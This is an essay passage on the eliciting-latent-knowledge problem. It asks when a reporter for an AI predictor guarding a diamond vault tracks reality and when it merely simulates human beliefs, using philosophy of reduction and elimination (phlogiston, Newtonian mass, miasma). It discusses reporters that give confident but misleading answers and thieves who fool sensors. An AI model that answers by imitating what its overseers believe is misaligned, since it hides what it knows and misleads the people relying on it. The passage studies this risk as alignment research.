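Allowing only linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's state, one that separates the inputs by some feature and one that changes the output. They found a variable in a language model that seemed to make masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are", even though a subject's gender doesn't affect whether an English verb is singular or plural. A map could join the guard's belief to the predicted scale reading in the same way, and the belief would then pass the test with the scale.

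They found a more plausible false match in a model that adds two-digit numbers. Changing one variable altered the tens digit as if the variable recorded whether to carry a one. But deleting the two-dimensional part of the state that contained this variable lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently did not need the variable to add.

### Checks on a candidate link

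Engineers with a candidate variable for "the diamond is in the vault" could try the following checks.

- Fix one bridge law for all runs before looking at the test labels. This excludes interpretations invented to suit each answer, but not a simple link to somebody's beliefs.
- Open the vault when the variable and the labels disagree. This can exclude noise and a copy of the labelers' beliefs, but not a copy of the beliefs of whoever opens the vault.
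- Change the variable and look at the predicted scale reading. This can exclude a variable that only affects what the guard does, but not one that the map has joined to the scale.
- Delete the variable and see whether predictions of the scale reading get worse. If they do, the link is less likely to be an accident of the map. If they don't, the variable may still be genuine, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.
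- Check whether the predictor computes the variable before it computes the video. One would expect this of the diamond's location but not of a viewer's belief, which depends on the video. However, Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then tell what people will believe before it can tell whether the theft will happen, so an early variable may still be a belief.
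- Compare cases that are nearly identical. Suppose a thief puts a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A reporter that answers "gone" nine times and then "safe" is probably following what people can see. But the Alignment Research Center points out that a small change in the predictor's state can mean a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" reverses a fact. So an abrupt change in the answers doesn't always mean that the link is wrong.
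- Compare the reporter with a network trained to predict what people will say. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to test whether two networks solve a task by the same method without first describing the method. On a task of recognising permutations, networks that sorted the numbers in different ways had an average similarity score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with networks that looked for duplicates. A high score here would suggest a copy of human beliefs. A low score would not exclude one, because training could produce a human simulator in a disguised form that is still simpler than the direct translator.

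## The range of outcomes from keeping a concept to eliminating it

Once engineers know how far the corrected theory departs from what people believe, and have reason to think the link is genuine, they still have to decide whether to keep, revise or eliminate the concept. These outcomes are parts of a continuous range that philosophers of reduction drew from the history of science.

### From smooth to bumpy

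Schaffner's 1977 model, as Endicott summarises it, orders cases by how strongly the corrected theory resembles the old one. A strong resemblance justifies keeping the things the old theory described, and a weak one justifies replacing them. Paul Churchland wrote in 1979 that a reduction, like a translation, can be good, poor or anywhere in between. Patricia Churchland added in 1986 that at the poor end, scientists identify nothing in the old theory with anything in the new one.

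*Intertheoretic Reduction*, by Churchland and Churchland, gives examples from across the range. Physicists identified light with electromagnetic waves, Newton's mechanics survives in relativity only in a modified form, and chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were once thought to give off. Bickle's 1998 book *Psychoneural Reduction* places four cases on a line, which Bickle (2012) reprints in *Structuralist Contributions*. Light is at the smooth end, followed by Kepler's laws, then temperature, with phlogiston at the other end.

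Even supporters of the same model disagree about familiar cases. Churchland and Churchland treat temperature as a case of plain identity, but Bickle places it closer to elimination because the identity holds exactly only in a mathematical limit that no real gas reaches.

It helps to look at which laws survived in each case.

| Concept | Laws the new theory recovers | Laws it gives up | The word today |
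|---|---|---|---|
| Light | reflection, refraction | light always travels in straight lines (it spreads out after a narrow slit) | kept |
| Temperature | the gas law, for thin gases | entropy never falls | kept |
| Newtonian mass | momentum is mass times velocity, at low speeds | one quantity fits all of Newton's laws at every speed | kept, with a choice of meaning |
| Caloric, a fluid of heat | a hot body loses as much heat as a cold one gains, if no work is done | the total amount of heat never changes | dropped |
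| Phlogiston | burning and rusting are the same kind of process | burning bodies give off a special substance | dropped |
| Aether, a medium for light waves | the equations for light and its speed | the medium has a state of rest | dropped |

The number of laws that survive doesn't predict whether scientists keep the word. Physicists gave up caloric, but engineers still rely on Sadi Carnot's 1824 result, which he worked out using caloric, that the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on two temperatures. Maxwell's equations didn't change when physicists gave up the aether. In both cases, the law that failed was the one that said what kind of thing the word named. Caloric was supposed to be a substance, and a substance shouldn't appear from nowhere, as heat seemed to when Count Rumford watched workers bore cannon in the 1790s. The aether was supposed to be a medium, and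 physicists expected to measure the Earth's motion through it but couldn't.

Physicists still had some choice about whether to keep the word "aether". In a 1920 lecture, Albert Einstein said that one could call the space of general relativity an aether, provided that nobody thought of it as having parts that move. Most other physicists didn't take up the suggestion. An engineer may face a similar choice if a predictor's model contains something close to "the vault" but not identical to it. The engineer should tell the owner which beliefs about the vault turned out to be false, as well as whether the word still applies.

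### Three kinds of link

Bickle tries to make this range more precise by asking how the things in the two theories correspond. Endicott describes three kinds of link in Bickle's scheme, each with its own outcome for the concept.

- A **homogeneous** link joins things that belong to both theories. The planets in Kepler's laws are also bodies in Newton's mechanics. This supports retention.
- A **mixed** link joins some things that are the same and some that are not. Particles exist in both Newton's mechanics and special relativity, but Newton's separate points of space and moments of time correspond to points of a single space-time. This supports revision.
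- A **heterogeneous** link joins theories that apply to much the same situations but share none of the things in question, like phlogiston and oxygen. This supports replacement.

The scheme would give the wrong result for the diamond if applied mechanically. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms. If the predictor's model contains atoms and nothing larger, no single item in it is the diamond, so the link is heterogeneous. This result is wrong because being made of atoms doesn't stop the object from being a diamond.

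Bickle gives similar examples. Mendel's genes correspond to sequences of molecules and the processes they take part in, and the rigid bodies of an older mechanics correspond to collections of particles. Bickle says that these things no longer exist in quite the way planets do, but that their roles in the old laws resemble the roles of the corresponding structures. Moulines described the old things as becoming "structured through reduction".

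We can learn how a concept would survive from the kind of link it has to the new theory, but we need another test to learn whether it does survive. We can check whether something in the new theory does most of what people expected of the thing the concept describes. A collection of carbon atoms stays on a pedestal, blocks light and presses on a scale, as people expect a diamond to, but nothing in the chemistry of oxygen does most of what people expected of phlogiston.

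Bickle also measures how bumpy a reduction is by the size of the blurs needed to make the two theories fit. He later concluded that this framework doesn't describe how molecular neuroscientists work. They alter a molecule and track the effect on behaviour. In one study, researchers engineered mice with a change to an enzyme involved in storing long-term memories. Their method is closer to changing a machine variable and watching the predicted scale reading than to comparing two sets of laws.

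### Phlogiston

Around 1700 the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory that everything that burns contains phlogiston, which escapes during burning. According to the theory, wood leaves ash because its phlogiston has gone, and a metal heated in air crumbles into a powder called a calx because it loses phlogiston. Charcoal burns almost completely, so it must be rich in phlogiston, and heating a calx with charcoal restores the metal by putting the phlogiston back. A candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston.

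Phlogiston theory was useful. It treated rusting as slow burning and smelting as the reverse of both, and chemists still group these processes together. It also explained why metals resemble each other more than their calxes do, since all metals were thought to contain phlogiston.

Metals get heavier when they turn into calx, which was a problem for the phlogiston theory. For example, 24 grams of magnesium burn to about 40 grams of white powder. If magnesium is this powder plus phlogiston, the phlogiston must weigh about minus 16 grams. Some chemists were willing to consider a substance with negative weight. Others suggested that something else entered the metal as the phlogiston left.

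Antoine Lavoisier's best-known experiment used mercury, which forms a red calx. He heated four ounces of it for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of air. Seven or eight cubic inches of the air disappeared, and a candle would not burn in what remained. He then heated the resulting 45 grains of calx more strongly, with no charcoal to supply phlogiston, and obtained 41.5 grains of mercury and seven or eight cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. The mercury had absorbed this gas from the air and then released it, and Lavoisier named it oxygen.

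Chemists could have kept part of the phlogiston theory by redefining phlogiston as a lack of oxygen. A body gains oxygen whenever, according to the old theory, it loses phlogiston, so this redefinition recovers many of the old laws and accounts for the minus 16 grams. But a lack of oxygen is not a substance and can't make metals shine, as phlogiston was supposed to.

Electrons fit better on that point. Metals give up electrons when they rust, and the electrons a metal's atoms share make it shiny. But ash and calx contain electrons too, and a burning log doesn't lose its electrons to the air. Richard Kirwan, one of the theory's last defenders, identified phlogiston with the gas we call hydrogen. Hydrogen burns, and it can turn some calxes back into metal, but metals don't generally contain it.

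Each of these candidates satisfies a few of the old beliefs, but none satisfies most of them, and the candidates have little to do with each other. That seems a better reason to eliminate the concept than the lack of an exact match. In a predictor, a similar warning sign would be one variable that fits what people believe about a concept's causes and another that fits what they believe about its effects, with nothing connecting the two.

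Some of what people said using an eliminated term can still be useful. Joseph Priestley produced oxygen in 1774 and called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought that air without phlogiston could absorb more of it from a candle. He also breathed some and reported that his chest felt light afterwards. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that in a report like this the phrase refers to oxygen, because Priestley was talking about the gas he had inhaled, even though his theory of it was wrong. People's old records about an eliminated concept may likewise contain observations worth translating one at a time.

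### Newtonian mass

Mass is a good example from the middle of the range. In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, *mv*. In special relativity it is *γmv*, where *m* is the mass of the body at rest and

*γ* = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

with *c* the speed of light. Newton's formula therefore gives too low a value, and the error grows with speed.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | *γ* | Newton's momentum is too low by |
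|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00005 | 0.005% |
| 10% | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.155 | 13.4% |
| 90% | 2.294 | 56.4% |

The Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft so far, has reached about 192 kilometres per second, or 0.064% of the speed of light. At that speed the error is about two parts in ten million.

The table shows the size of the mismatch in one law, but it doesn't settle what the word "mass" refers to. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed. Relativity has no quantity that fits both beliefs. Rest mass, *m*, is the same at every speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass, *γm*, gives the right momentum but increases with speed.

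Hartry Field discussed such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field argued that "mass", as Newtonians used it, partially refers to both quantities rather than definitely to either. On his account, a sentence about mass is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false if the readings disagree.

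Most physicists today use "mass" only for rest mass. This is weak evidence that rest mass was always the better candidate, because a later choice of words shows little about what earlier physicists meant. Churchland and Churchland conclude, more radically, that no intrinsic property such as mass has the same value for all observers in uniform motion. That is true of relativistic mass and length, but not of rest mass. Someone who chooses rest mass as the counterpart of the earlier concept will say that the concept survived and one law about it needed correction, while someone who chooses relativistic mass will think that the concept itself changed.

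A reporter could follow Field's rule if the predictor has separate variables for the diamond being inside the vault's walls and being under the vault's protection. The reporter would answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" if both variables are positive, and "no" if both are negative. If they disagree, as when a technician has turned off the protection while the diamond sits on its pedestal, the reporter should give both values instead of choosing one. The owner would rarely notice the difference between the variables, since they normally agree.

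### When one word covers several things

Some concepts have more than two candidates, and nothing singles out any of them. Taylor and Vickers (2016), in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, say that a concept has fragmented when a term that people assumed had one meaning turns out to have several, each useful for a different purpose and none of them privileged. They list twenty examples, including species, memory, health and probability, and consider ten of them more controversial.

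They expect many more. Exact definitions nearly always meet counterexamples, but researchers keep some of the failed definitions because each works well for certain cases. Researchers also keep discovering things that are similar but not identical to what they already study, and they stretch old words to cover them.

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks that psychologists should stop using the term "concept". He argues that it covers several kinds of mental representation, such as memories of particular examples and summaries of typical features, that have too little in common to support general laws. He finds that "life" is also used in several ways. Defining life by the capacity to evolve suits laboratory scientists who build artificial organisms, because they can watch for evolution. This definition is much less useful for a probe looking for life on another planet, because the probe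 won't be there long enough to detect evolution.

Many concepts remain useful after they split. Chemists have several definitions of an acid. Johannes Brønsted and Thomas Lowry defined it as something that gives up a proton, and Gilbert Lewis as something that accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride is an acid by Lewis's definition but not by Brønsted and Lowry's, because it contains no hydrogen to supply the proton. Chemists don't conclude from this that there are no acids. Psychologists also still talk about memory after dividing it into working memory, long-term memory and other kinds.

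Taylor and Vickers take a middle position, in which one might drop a term in one discussion and keep it in another. The case for dropping it is stronger if people use it for many theoretical purposes, and if a conclusion depends heavily on exactly what it means. Their example is a dispute over whether classical electrodynamics is consistent. The two sides included almost the same things in the theory, but the small difference made it consistent on one side's definition and inconsistent on the other's. By contrast, mathematicians can keep the word "geometry", although it has many meanings, because their formal work doesn't depend on it.

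They also distinguish dropping a word from denying that something exists. Ramsey emphasizes this distinction in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, and finds it ironic that people who call the splitting of a concept "eliminativism" put two different things under one label, which is what they tell others not to do.

Splitting is therefore usually a reason to revise a concept rather than eliminate it, since everything the word covered still exists. How much the reporter has to say about the split depends on why the owner is asking. An owner who is curious whether the diamond is in the vault may be happy with the old phrase. An owner deciding whether to call the police needs separate answers about the walls and the protection, because the decision depends on the difference between them.

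### Does the spectrum lean towards elimination?

Endicott argues that Bickle's version of the model eliminates far more than it appears to. The problem arises with concepts we define by what something does, such as "amplifier". Amplifiers can contain very different circuits, and the same circuit can serve different purposes in different devices, so no physical type matches the concept. Hooker and Bickle propose to identify each amplifier with a particular circuit, but not to identify the general property of being an amplifier with anything.

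Endicott replies that this leaves the concept without a place on the spectrum. It can't be at the smooth end, because the two ways of classifying things cut across each other. If it is at the other end, there are no amplifiers, so no particular amplifier can be identical with a circuit, just as no sample of phlogiston can be identical with anything. Hooker and Bickle accept that some of these general terms refer to no property. Endicott finds this unacceptable for a field as successful as electrical engineering.

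In his later work, Endicott objects to the spectrum itself because it has room only for theories that reduce, theories that scientists replace, and mixtures of these. He wants to add theories whose general concepts neither reduce nor need replacing, although each particular thing they describe is identical with something physical. This addition would be useful for the vault. Locks, guards and alarms protect things in unrelated ways, so "protected" may have no counterpart in the predictor that holds in every case. The reporter could still work out, case by case, whether anything is protecting the diamond.

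Wright (2000), in *Eliminativist Undercurrents in the New Wave Model of Psychoneural Reduction*, objects that reduction and elimination are different kinds of outcome. Refining a description can be a matter of degree, but the thing described either exists or it doesn't, so elimination can't be an extreme case of refinement. Wright adds that the model pushes concepts towards elimination over time. As the lower-level theory develops and the everyday one stays the same, they match less well, until people conclude that the everyday things never existed. But a better theory might just describe the same things more accurately.

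Wright is correct that existence has no degrees, but evidence for it can be stronger or weaker, and a continuous measurement can support a yes-or-no verdict, as a blood test can. The objection does establish that a poor match alone doesn't show that something doesn't exist. That conclusion needs a further reason, and the drift Wright describes would be a bad one. A predictor's model will probably become more detailed every year while people's beliefs about diamonds stay much the same, but this won't make diamonds any less real.

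A poor match may also mean that the new theory is wrong or incomplete. Churchland and Churchland recall that from 1864 to 1905 many physicists expected to reduce Maxwell's electromagnetic theory to the mechanics of the aether. The attempt failed, and physicists kept Maxwell's theory and gave up the aether. Similarly, chemical and mechanical sources of energy could have kept the stars shining for only some tens of millions of years, far less than geologists needed. Lord Kelvin trusted the physics and concluded that the stars were young, but the physics of his day didn't include nuclear energy. If a half-trained predictor's model can't account for diamonds staying where people put them, the predictor may just need more training.

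### Successors and neighbours

In *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, McCauley (1986) uses levels to distinguish cases where elimination would be justified from cases where it would be ruled out. Chemistry is at a higher level than subatomic physics because it deals with larger and more organised units, and biology is higher still. Two theories may follow one another at the same level, like the phlogiston and oxygen theories, or exist side by side at different levels, like biology and chemistry. In either case, the theories may match well or poorly, which gives four situations.

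| | Good match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|
| **One theory succeeds another at the same level** | the new theory corrects the old, which remains useful for calculation | scientists soon eliminate the old theory |
| **Two theories at different levels at the same time** | each limits what the other can plausibly claim, and the lower one can do some of the upper one's work | both survive and explain different aspects of the same events |

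When two theories at the same level conflict badly, scientists have to choose between them because both are meant to explain the same things, whereas theories at different levels serve different purposes. McCauley cites William Wimsatt's observation that a poor translation between levels makes the upper theory harder to replace, because it is then the only practical way to handle the regularities it describes. On the spectrum, the same poor translation would count in favour of eliminating it.

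A theory that closely matches its successor can still be eliminated eventually, because small corrections accumulate over generations of later theories. Part of Galileo's work survives as an approximation, but his idea that some circular motion is natural disappeared during the seventeenth century, along with most of medieval mechanics.

McCauley and Bechtel, in *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory*, point out that the usual examples of elimination, including phlogiston, caloric and the aether, all involve successive theories within one science. They add more recent cases, such as bacterial infection replacing acute gastric dysfunction as the explanation of ulcers. They also say that in the past century and a half no established science has disappeared because scientists couldn't connect its main theories to those of a more basic science. They restrict this claim to well-established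 sciences from different families, such as physics and biology, and say that a theory's survival also depends on other things, including how much evidence supports it and how fruitfully it interacts with its neighbours.

The history doesn't fit this rule neatly. Churchland and Churchland's list of eliminated things also includes the vital spirit, which was once thought to distinguish living bodies from dead matter. Much of the case against it came from chemists, who work at a lower level than the physiologists who believed in it. McCauley could reply that the vital spirit was a rival explanation of the chemistry, and so belonged to the same level. But if we can decide which level a theory belongs to only after seeing what happened to it, the rule is not much help in predicting what will happen to it. The evidence for the rule also comes from established sciences, and extends to everyday beliefs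 about diamonds only by analogy.

McCauley expects science eventually to replace much of common-sense psychology. He thinks the replacement will come from experimental psychology, which studies people at the same level as common-sense psychology does, rather than from neuroscience.

### Three ways a predictor's model can differ from ours

McCauley's distinction is useful for thinking about a predictor because the predictor's model might differ from people's in more than one way. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch.

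The predictor might work at a lower level, with atoms in place of solid objects, although Christiano and colleagues think such a deep difference in physics is unlikely. By McCauley's argument, people would then still have reason to keep the concept of a diamond, even if it translated very poorly into the predictor's terms. The poor translation would make the concept more valuable, because nobody can plan a day's work at the vault atom by atom. Christiano and colleagues are also relatively hopeful about finding the translation in this case, because scientists could study how the lower-level structures give rise to the familiar ones.

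Alternatively, the predictor might work at a higher level. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without considering what any individual believes or wants. In the vault example, a predictor might forecast a city's burglaries and insurance claims very accurately without having a variable for this particular diamond. A search for the diamond would find nothing, but this would show only that the predictor doesn't track it. The diamond could still exist, just as shops exist even if an economist's model of inflation leaves them out.

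Failing to find a concept in the predictor therefore doesn't always justify eliminating it. Chemists had a better account of the same burning metals, and it left no room for phlogiston. In the burglary case, the predictor has no account of the diamond at all. The reporter can't honestly say "yes" or "no" in either case. The owner should stop using a concept that turns out to be like phlogiston, but if the predictor just lacks an account of the diamond, the owner should keep the concept and look for the diamond some other way.

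Christiano and colleagues expect that a high-level predictor would still be good at predicting what individual people say. A reporter trained on it could therefore easily become a human simulator, and its confident answers would hide the fact that the predictor contains nothing to report.

Christiano and colleagues worry by far the most about messy mismatches, which don't fit into levels at all. They suggest that a model might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy. They add that we may lack the language to describe such models. But they also consider it plausible that large networks mostly use familiar concepts that nobody has located yet.

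McCauley's rule can't be applied here, because one can't tell whether a tangle of correlations is a rival to people's beliefs about diamonds or a neighbour of them. Engineers can still compare predictions. If people who rely on their ordinary beliefs forecast where diamonds will be about as well as the predictor forecasts the video and the scale, then those beliefs describe something real, and failing to find it in the network is a shortcoming of the search. If the predictor does much better, most clearly where people's beliefs go wrong, there is reason to doubt the concept itself.

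## Where to stop identifying a concept and declare it eliminated

Deciding whether to keep or eliminate a concept is easy at the extremes. A diamond made of atoms is still a diamond, and chemists lost nothing when they stopped looking for phlogiston. But some concepts will fit the predictor's model only moderately well, and someone has to decide how bad the fit can get before the reporter stops answering in the owner's words.

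### A matter of degree

Churchland and Churchland don't mark any boundaries on their spectrum. In their examples of elimination, the new theory couldn't reconstruct the things the old one described, but it was so clearly better that scientists adopted it anyway, along with the more useful set of things it described. Elimination is therefore partly a judgement about usefulness, and there may be no exact point at which it becomes correct.

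They also expect research on the brain to modify some people's conceptions of human freedom and eliminate others. So the same word might be kept in one case and eliminated in another, depending on what people believe about it. An insurer who takes "in the vault" to mean "inside the walls" might be able to keep the phrase, while a buyer who takes it to mean that nobody could possibly steal the diamond might have to give it up.

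A vague boundary is often harmless. Geographers, for example, don't need to know exactly when a hill becomes a mountain. But the vault's owner will use the reporter's answer to decide whether to call the police or go to bed. The reporter therefore needs a cutoff from somewhere, even though the fit between a concept and a model may vary by degrees.

### Theories of reference

The cutoff might come from the philosophy of language. "Lightning" refers to something and "phlogiston" doesn't, so a correct theory of how words refer should settle the cases in between. Philosophers have mostly tried this on beliefs and desires. Eliminativists hold that these don't exist, because the everyday psychology that mentions them is badly wrong about how minds work.

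In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich points out that this argument lacks the theory of reference it needs to get from "the theory is badly wrong" to "the things don't exist". The obvious candidates for such a theory give extreme results.

On a simple description theory, a term refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of what people say about it. If a few mistakes are enough to stop a term from referring, almost every concept would be eliminated, since every current theory probably contains a few. Horgan and Woodward make a related complaint that arguments by Paul Churchland and by Stich set an "implausibly stringent" standard for how everyday psychology must fit with lower-level theories. They accept that everyday psychology could fail, for instance if the correct psychology were a radical form of behaviourism.

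On a causal-historical theory, a term refers to whatever people were in contact with when they introduced it, and later speakers inherit the reference however mistaken they are. William Lycan leans towards this theory and expects "belief" to refer to some real inner state, which may have only a few of the properties people ascribe to it. Stich replies that the theory makes it hard to eliminate anything. One could say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen, and that earlier chemists were just wrong about a lot of things.

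The causal-historical theory could also mislead the vault's owner. Suppose a dealer delivered a glass copy on the first day and the owner named it the Blue Star. The name has referred to the glass ever since, so a reporter could truthfully say that the Blue Star is in the vault.

Stich and two colleagues once suggested that the right theory must lie somewhere in between. Stich later concluded that there is no correct theory of reference for such cases, and that the eliminativist's claim is probably neither true nor false.

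*What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?* (Cohnitz, 2007) describes a small survey that provides some evidence for this. Stich told people what Democritus said about atoms, or what Mendel said about genes, and then what modern science says, and asked whether the two accounts were about the same things. Stich dropped the project after about a hundred responses because people agreed so little that he could see no shared principle. This was only a pilot study, and people who disagree about Democritus's atoms might still agree about diamonds. But it suggests that engineers can't find the cutoff just by asking people what their words refer to.

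Stich also argued for a time that the question was uninteresting, since people favour one relation between words and things over another only by historical accident. John Searle and Christopher Gauker persuaded him that something was wrong with this argument, because the same reasoning would make it uninteresting whether black holes exist.

In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich (1998) object to arguments from reference, which have three steps. A philosopher adopts a theory of reference, concludes from it that "belief" does or doesn't refer to anything, and then concludes that beliefs do or don't exist. The last step assumes that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. Bishop and Stich accept this principle, but they say that nobody has shown that any particular theory of reference satisfies it. At most one theory can satisfy it, because the theories disagree about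 what words refer to.

Cohnitz thinks the missing step is available, because if a theory of reference gives the right results for undisputed terms, we have reason to trust it on disputed ones. He also thinks two otherwise convincing theories are unlikely to disagree only about "belief". Michael Bishop responded that arguments based on a theory of reference would then work only in a small share of cases, because people would need some other way to settle the undisputed ones first. Cohnitz doesn't mind this limit, as long as the remaining cases are the interesting ones.

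Both points apply to a reporter. Engineers can test a way of assigning reference on thousands of ordinary questions about diamonds and doors, and good results should count in its favor. But every reasonable theory agrees on the ordinary cases, so a strict theory and a loose one could have the same record and still give opposite answers about a half-replaced diamond.

### What people used the concept for

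A more practical approach is to look at what people have used the concept for. Rosaler uses "reduction" for the general requirement that one description cover the whole range of another's successful applications. Those applications then determine how much error is acceptable. Suppose the owner has used "in the vault" to decide when to call the police and when to fetch the diamond for an exhibition. Both purposes require knowing the diamond's position only to within a metre or so, for the next few hours. A machine variable that provides this is good enough, even if it doesn't determine whether a diamond halfway through the door is in the vault.

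Rosaler's reductions range from a single derivation that covers every case, as with Kepler's planets, to a separate derivation for each system. A concept might therefore map onto an AI's variables in nearly all its uses but not in two or three, and no one would have to decide whether the concept as a whole had been eliminated.

This seems the best source for the size of the tolerance, but it doesn't settle whether to keep or eliminate the concept. The oxygen theory also explains the phlogiston theory's successes, without phlogiston. To keep a concept, one also has to find something responsible for its successes. Past uses also provide little evidence about situations nobody has met before, which worry the vault's owner most.

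### Rescuing what people care about

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, takes the position most favourable to keeping concepts. A utility function assigns each outcome a value according to how much an agent wants it. The article holds that discovering what things are made of should not, by default, change these values.

Arbital's main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members might despair, thinking there is "really" no heat. Arbital treats this despair as a choice, not required by physics, to value heat only if it is basic to physics. They could instead accept that warm water does contain heat, and that heat is as good as before even though it turned out to have parts.

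Arbital admits that consistency can't settle the matter, since someone who has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as someone who now cares about the motion of particles. Arbital addresses its argument to people who are still confused, and suggests that they'd be sorry to end up valuing nothing. The argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who has already stopped caring.

The policy also has limits. If the species had decided that caloric, the imaginary fluid of heat, was what they valued, Arbital would have them go back to their feelings about warmth and start again from there, rather than find the nearest real fluid and value that. If they had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of fireplaces as a single thing, they might have to decide what to do about each.

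Arbital leaves open which explicit moral theories to rescue. One could keep them unless doing so requires an enormous stretch, distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or keep only the feelings people had before they formed any theory. Going back too far could discard beliefs people still value. The belief that everyone has equal rights came partly from the belief that God created all souls equal, and many people who no longer hold the religious belief would be horrified to lose the belief in equal rights. But people have also built many moral theories that are incoherent or cruel.

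Churchland and Churchland warn against the opposite mistake, turning people's present confusions into a standard that every future theory has to meet. The two positions are compatible, since Arbital's is mostly about what people value and the Churchlands' is mostly about what people believe about the world.

A reporter that rescued concepts too readily would be dangerous. If a thief had left a glass copy, the reporter might decide that the copy was the nearest thing to the diamond and answer "yes" when asked whether the diamond was still there. A related Arbital article opens with the question of whether you should bring lemonade to someone who asks for orange juice when you know there is none. Perhaps you should, but you should say that it's lemonade. Likewise, the reporter should describe what is on the pedestal and let the owner decide whether to care about it in the same way as the diamond.

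### Four borderline cases

Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by requiring a reporter to answer only questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. They don't count a failure in a borderline case against a training method, but they do say what they would like a reporter to do in several such cases.

Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but the people questioning it believe in miasma. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way these people can explain so many illnesses at once. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes such clusters of illness, and people have been calling it miasma. If a bioterrorist instead gets the guest list and poisons everyone on it, people might still blame miasma, but the AI should not,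 because the poisoner has produced the same pattern only by coincidence.

If an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, someone might still ask it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. It should say "yes", even if nothing in its model stays the same, because being the same chair explains why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05. If somebody had swapped the chair for a copy, the two would look alike because they chose the copy to match. If somebody had replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, it might be unclear whether it was the same chair, but it would still be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

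Suppose people ask an AI to make a strawberry from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't require a reporter to say whether the result is really a strawberry, since it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. But people can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry comes from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant. If people keep asking, they eventually reach plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual, and nobody doubts that those were strawberry plants. The manufactured strawberry has no such history, so the reporter may have to say that its atoms came together by chance, or that something happened which people can't understand.

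Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain affected a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it was random" as an explanation, because people never had a better one and don't understand the detailed chemistry of neurons either. Now suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this, which is that Bob knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain, works out the answer and makes him say it, the reporter must not say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school.

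All four cases suggest the same rule. A concept explains why certain things occur together, such as ten illnesses after one party. The reporter should apply the concept to whatever normally makes them occur together, and withhold it when something else does.

In the vault, the camera picture, the scale and a jeweller's inspection normally agree because the diamond is on the pedestal. If they agree because a thief has hacked the camera, put a weight on the scale and bribed the jeweller, then "the diamond is in the vault" is false, even though all the observations it was supposed to explain remain. Christiano and colleagues note that such a scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look normal. Engineers could look for this in the predictor's model by changing what the observers expect to see. A real diamond would look the same, but a thief who wanted to fool the observers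 would have to change the picture.

The rule depends on what counts as normal, which can change. If machines made most of the world's strawberries, people would probably call the results strawberries without hesitation. The rule also gives people less protection than they might want. The standard in the "7" example allows a reporter to describe a clever plan as chance if people can't understand how it works. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to deal with subtle manipulation by other means.

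### Why doctors dropped miasma

Doctors concluded that miasma didn't exist, not that it had turned out to be germs. This verdict differs from the one Christiano and colleagues recommend.

One reason is that miasma was supposed to explain much more than the illnesses at one party. People believed that bad air from rotting matter caused cholera, malaria and many other diseases. But cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, and mosquitoes carry malaria. Miasma seemed to explain why people caught malaria near marshes, where mosquitoes breed, and why cholera struck dirty districts, where sewage got into the drinking water. The rule gives us one cause when we apply it to the party, but several causes with little in common when we apply it to everything miasma was supposed to explain.

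The other reason is that doctors could teach people about germs, whereas the AI in the example has to answer people who know only about miasma. If it says "no", they may conclude that the ten illnesses were unrelated. If it says "yes", they will correctly suspect the party, and they may open the windows, which helps a little against flu. But they may also think it safe to visit a sick friend whose room smells fresh. So "yes" is a good answer for someone who wants to know whether the illnesses had a common cause, but a poor one for someone who wants to avoid catching the disease.

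On Kitcher's view, as Bishop and Stich describe it, what a term refers to on a given occasion depends on what the speaker mainly intends, so the same term can refer to something on one occasion and to nothing on another. When Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" to mean the gas he had breathed, he referred to oxygen. When he used it to mean what remains after one removes from air the substance that burning gives off, he referred to nothing, because burning gives off no such substance. Similarly, if a guest blames "the miasma" and means whatever made everyone ill that night, the word refers to a virus. If the guest means a vapour from the nearby marsh, it refers to nothing, because there was no such vapour.

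Kitcher also distinguishes the things scientists use to solve problems from the things that apparently have to exist for the solutions to be true. Nineteenth-century physicists constantly used light waves in their explanations but rarely used the aether, and later physics kept only the light waves. This suggests checking whether a doubtful concept has ever contributed to a successful prediction, or whether people merely assumed it had to exist.

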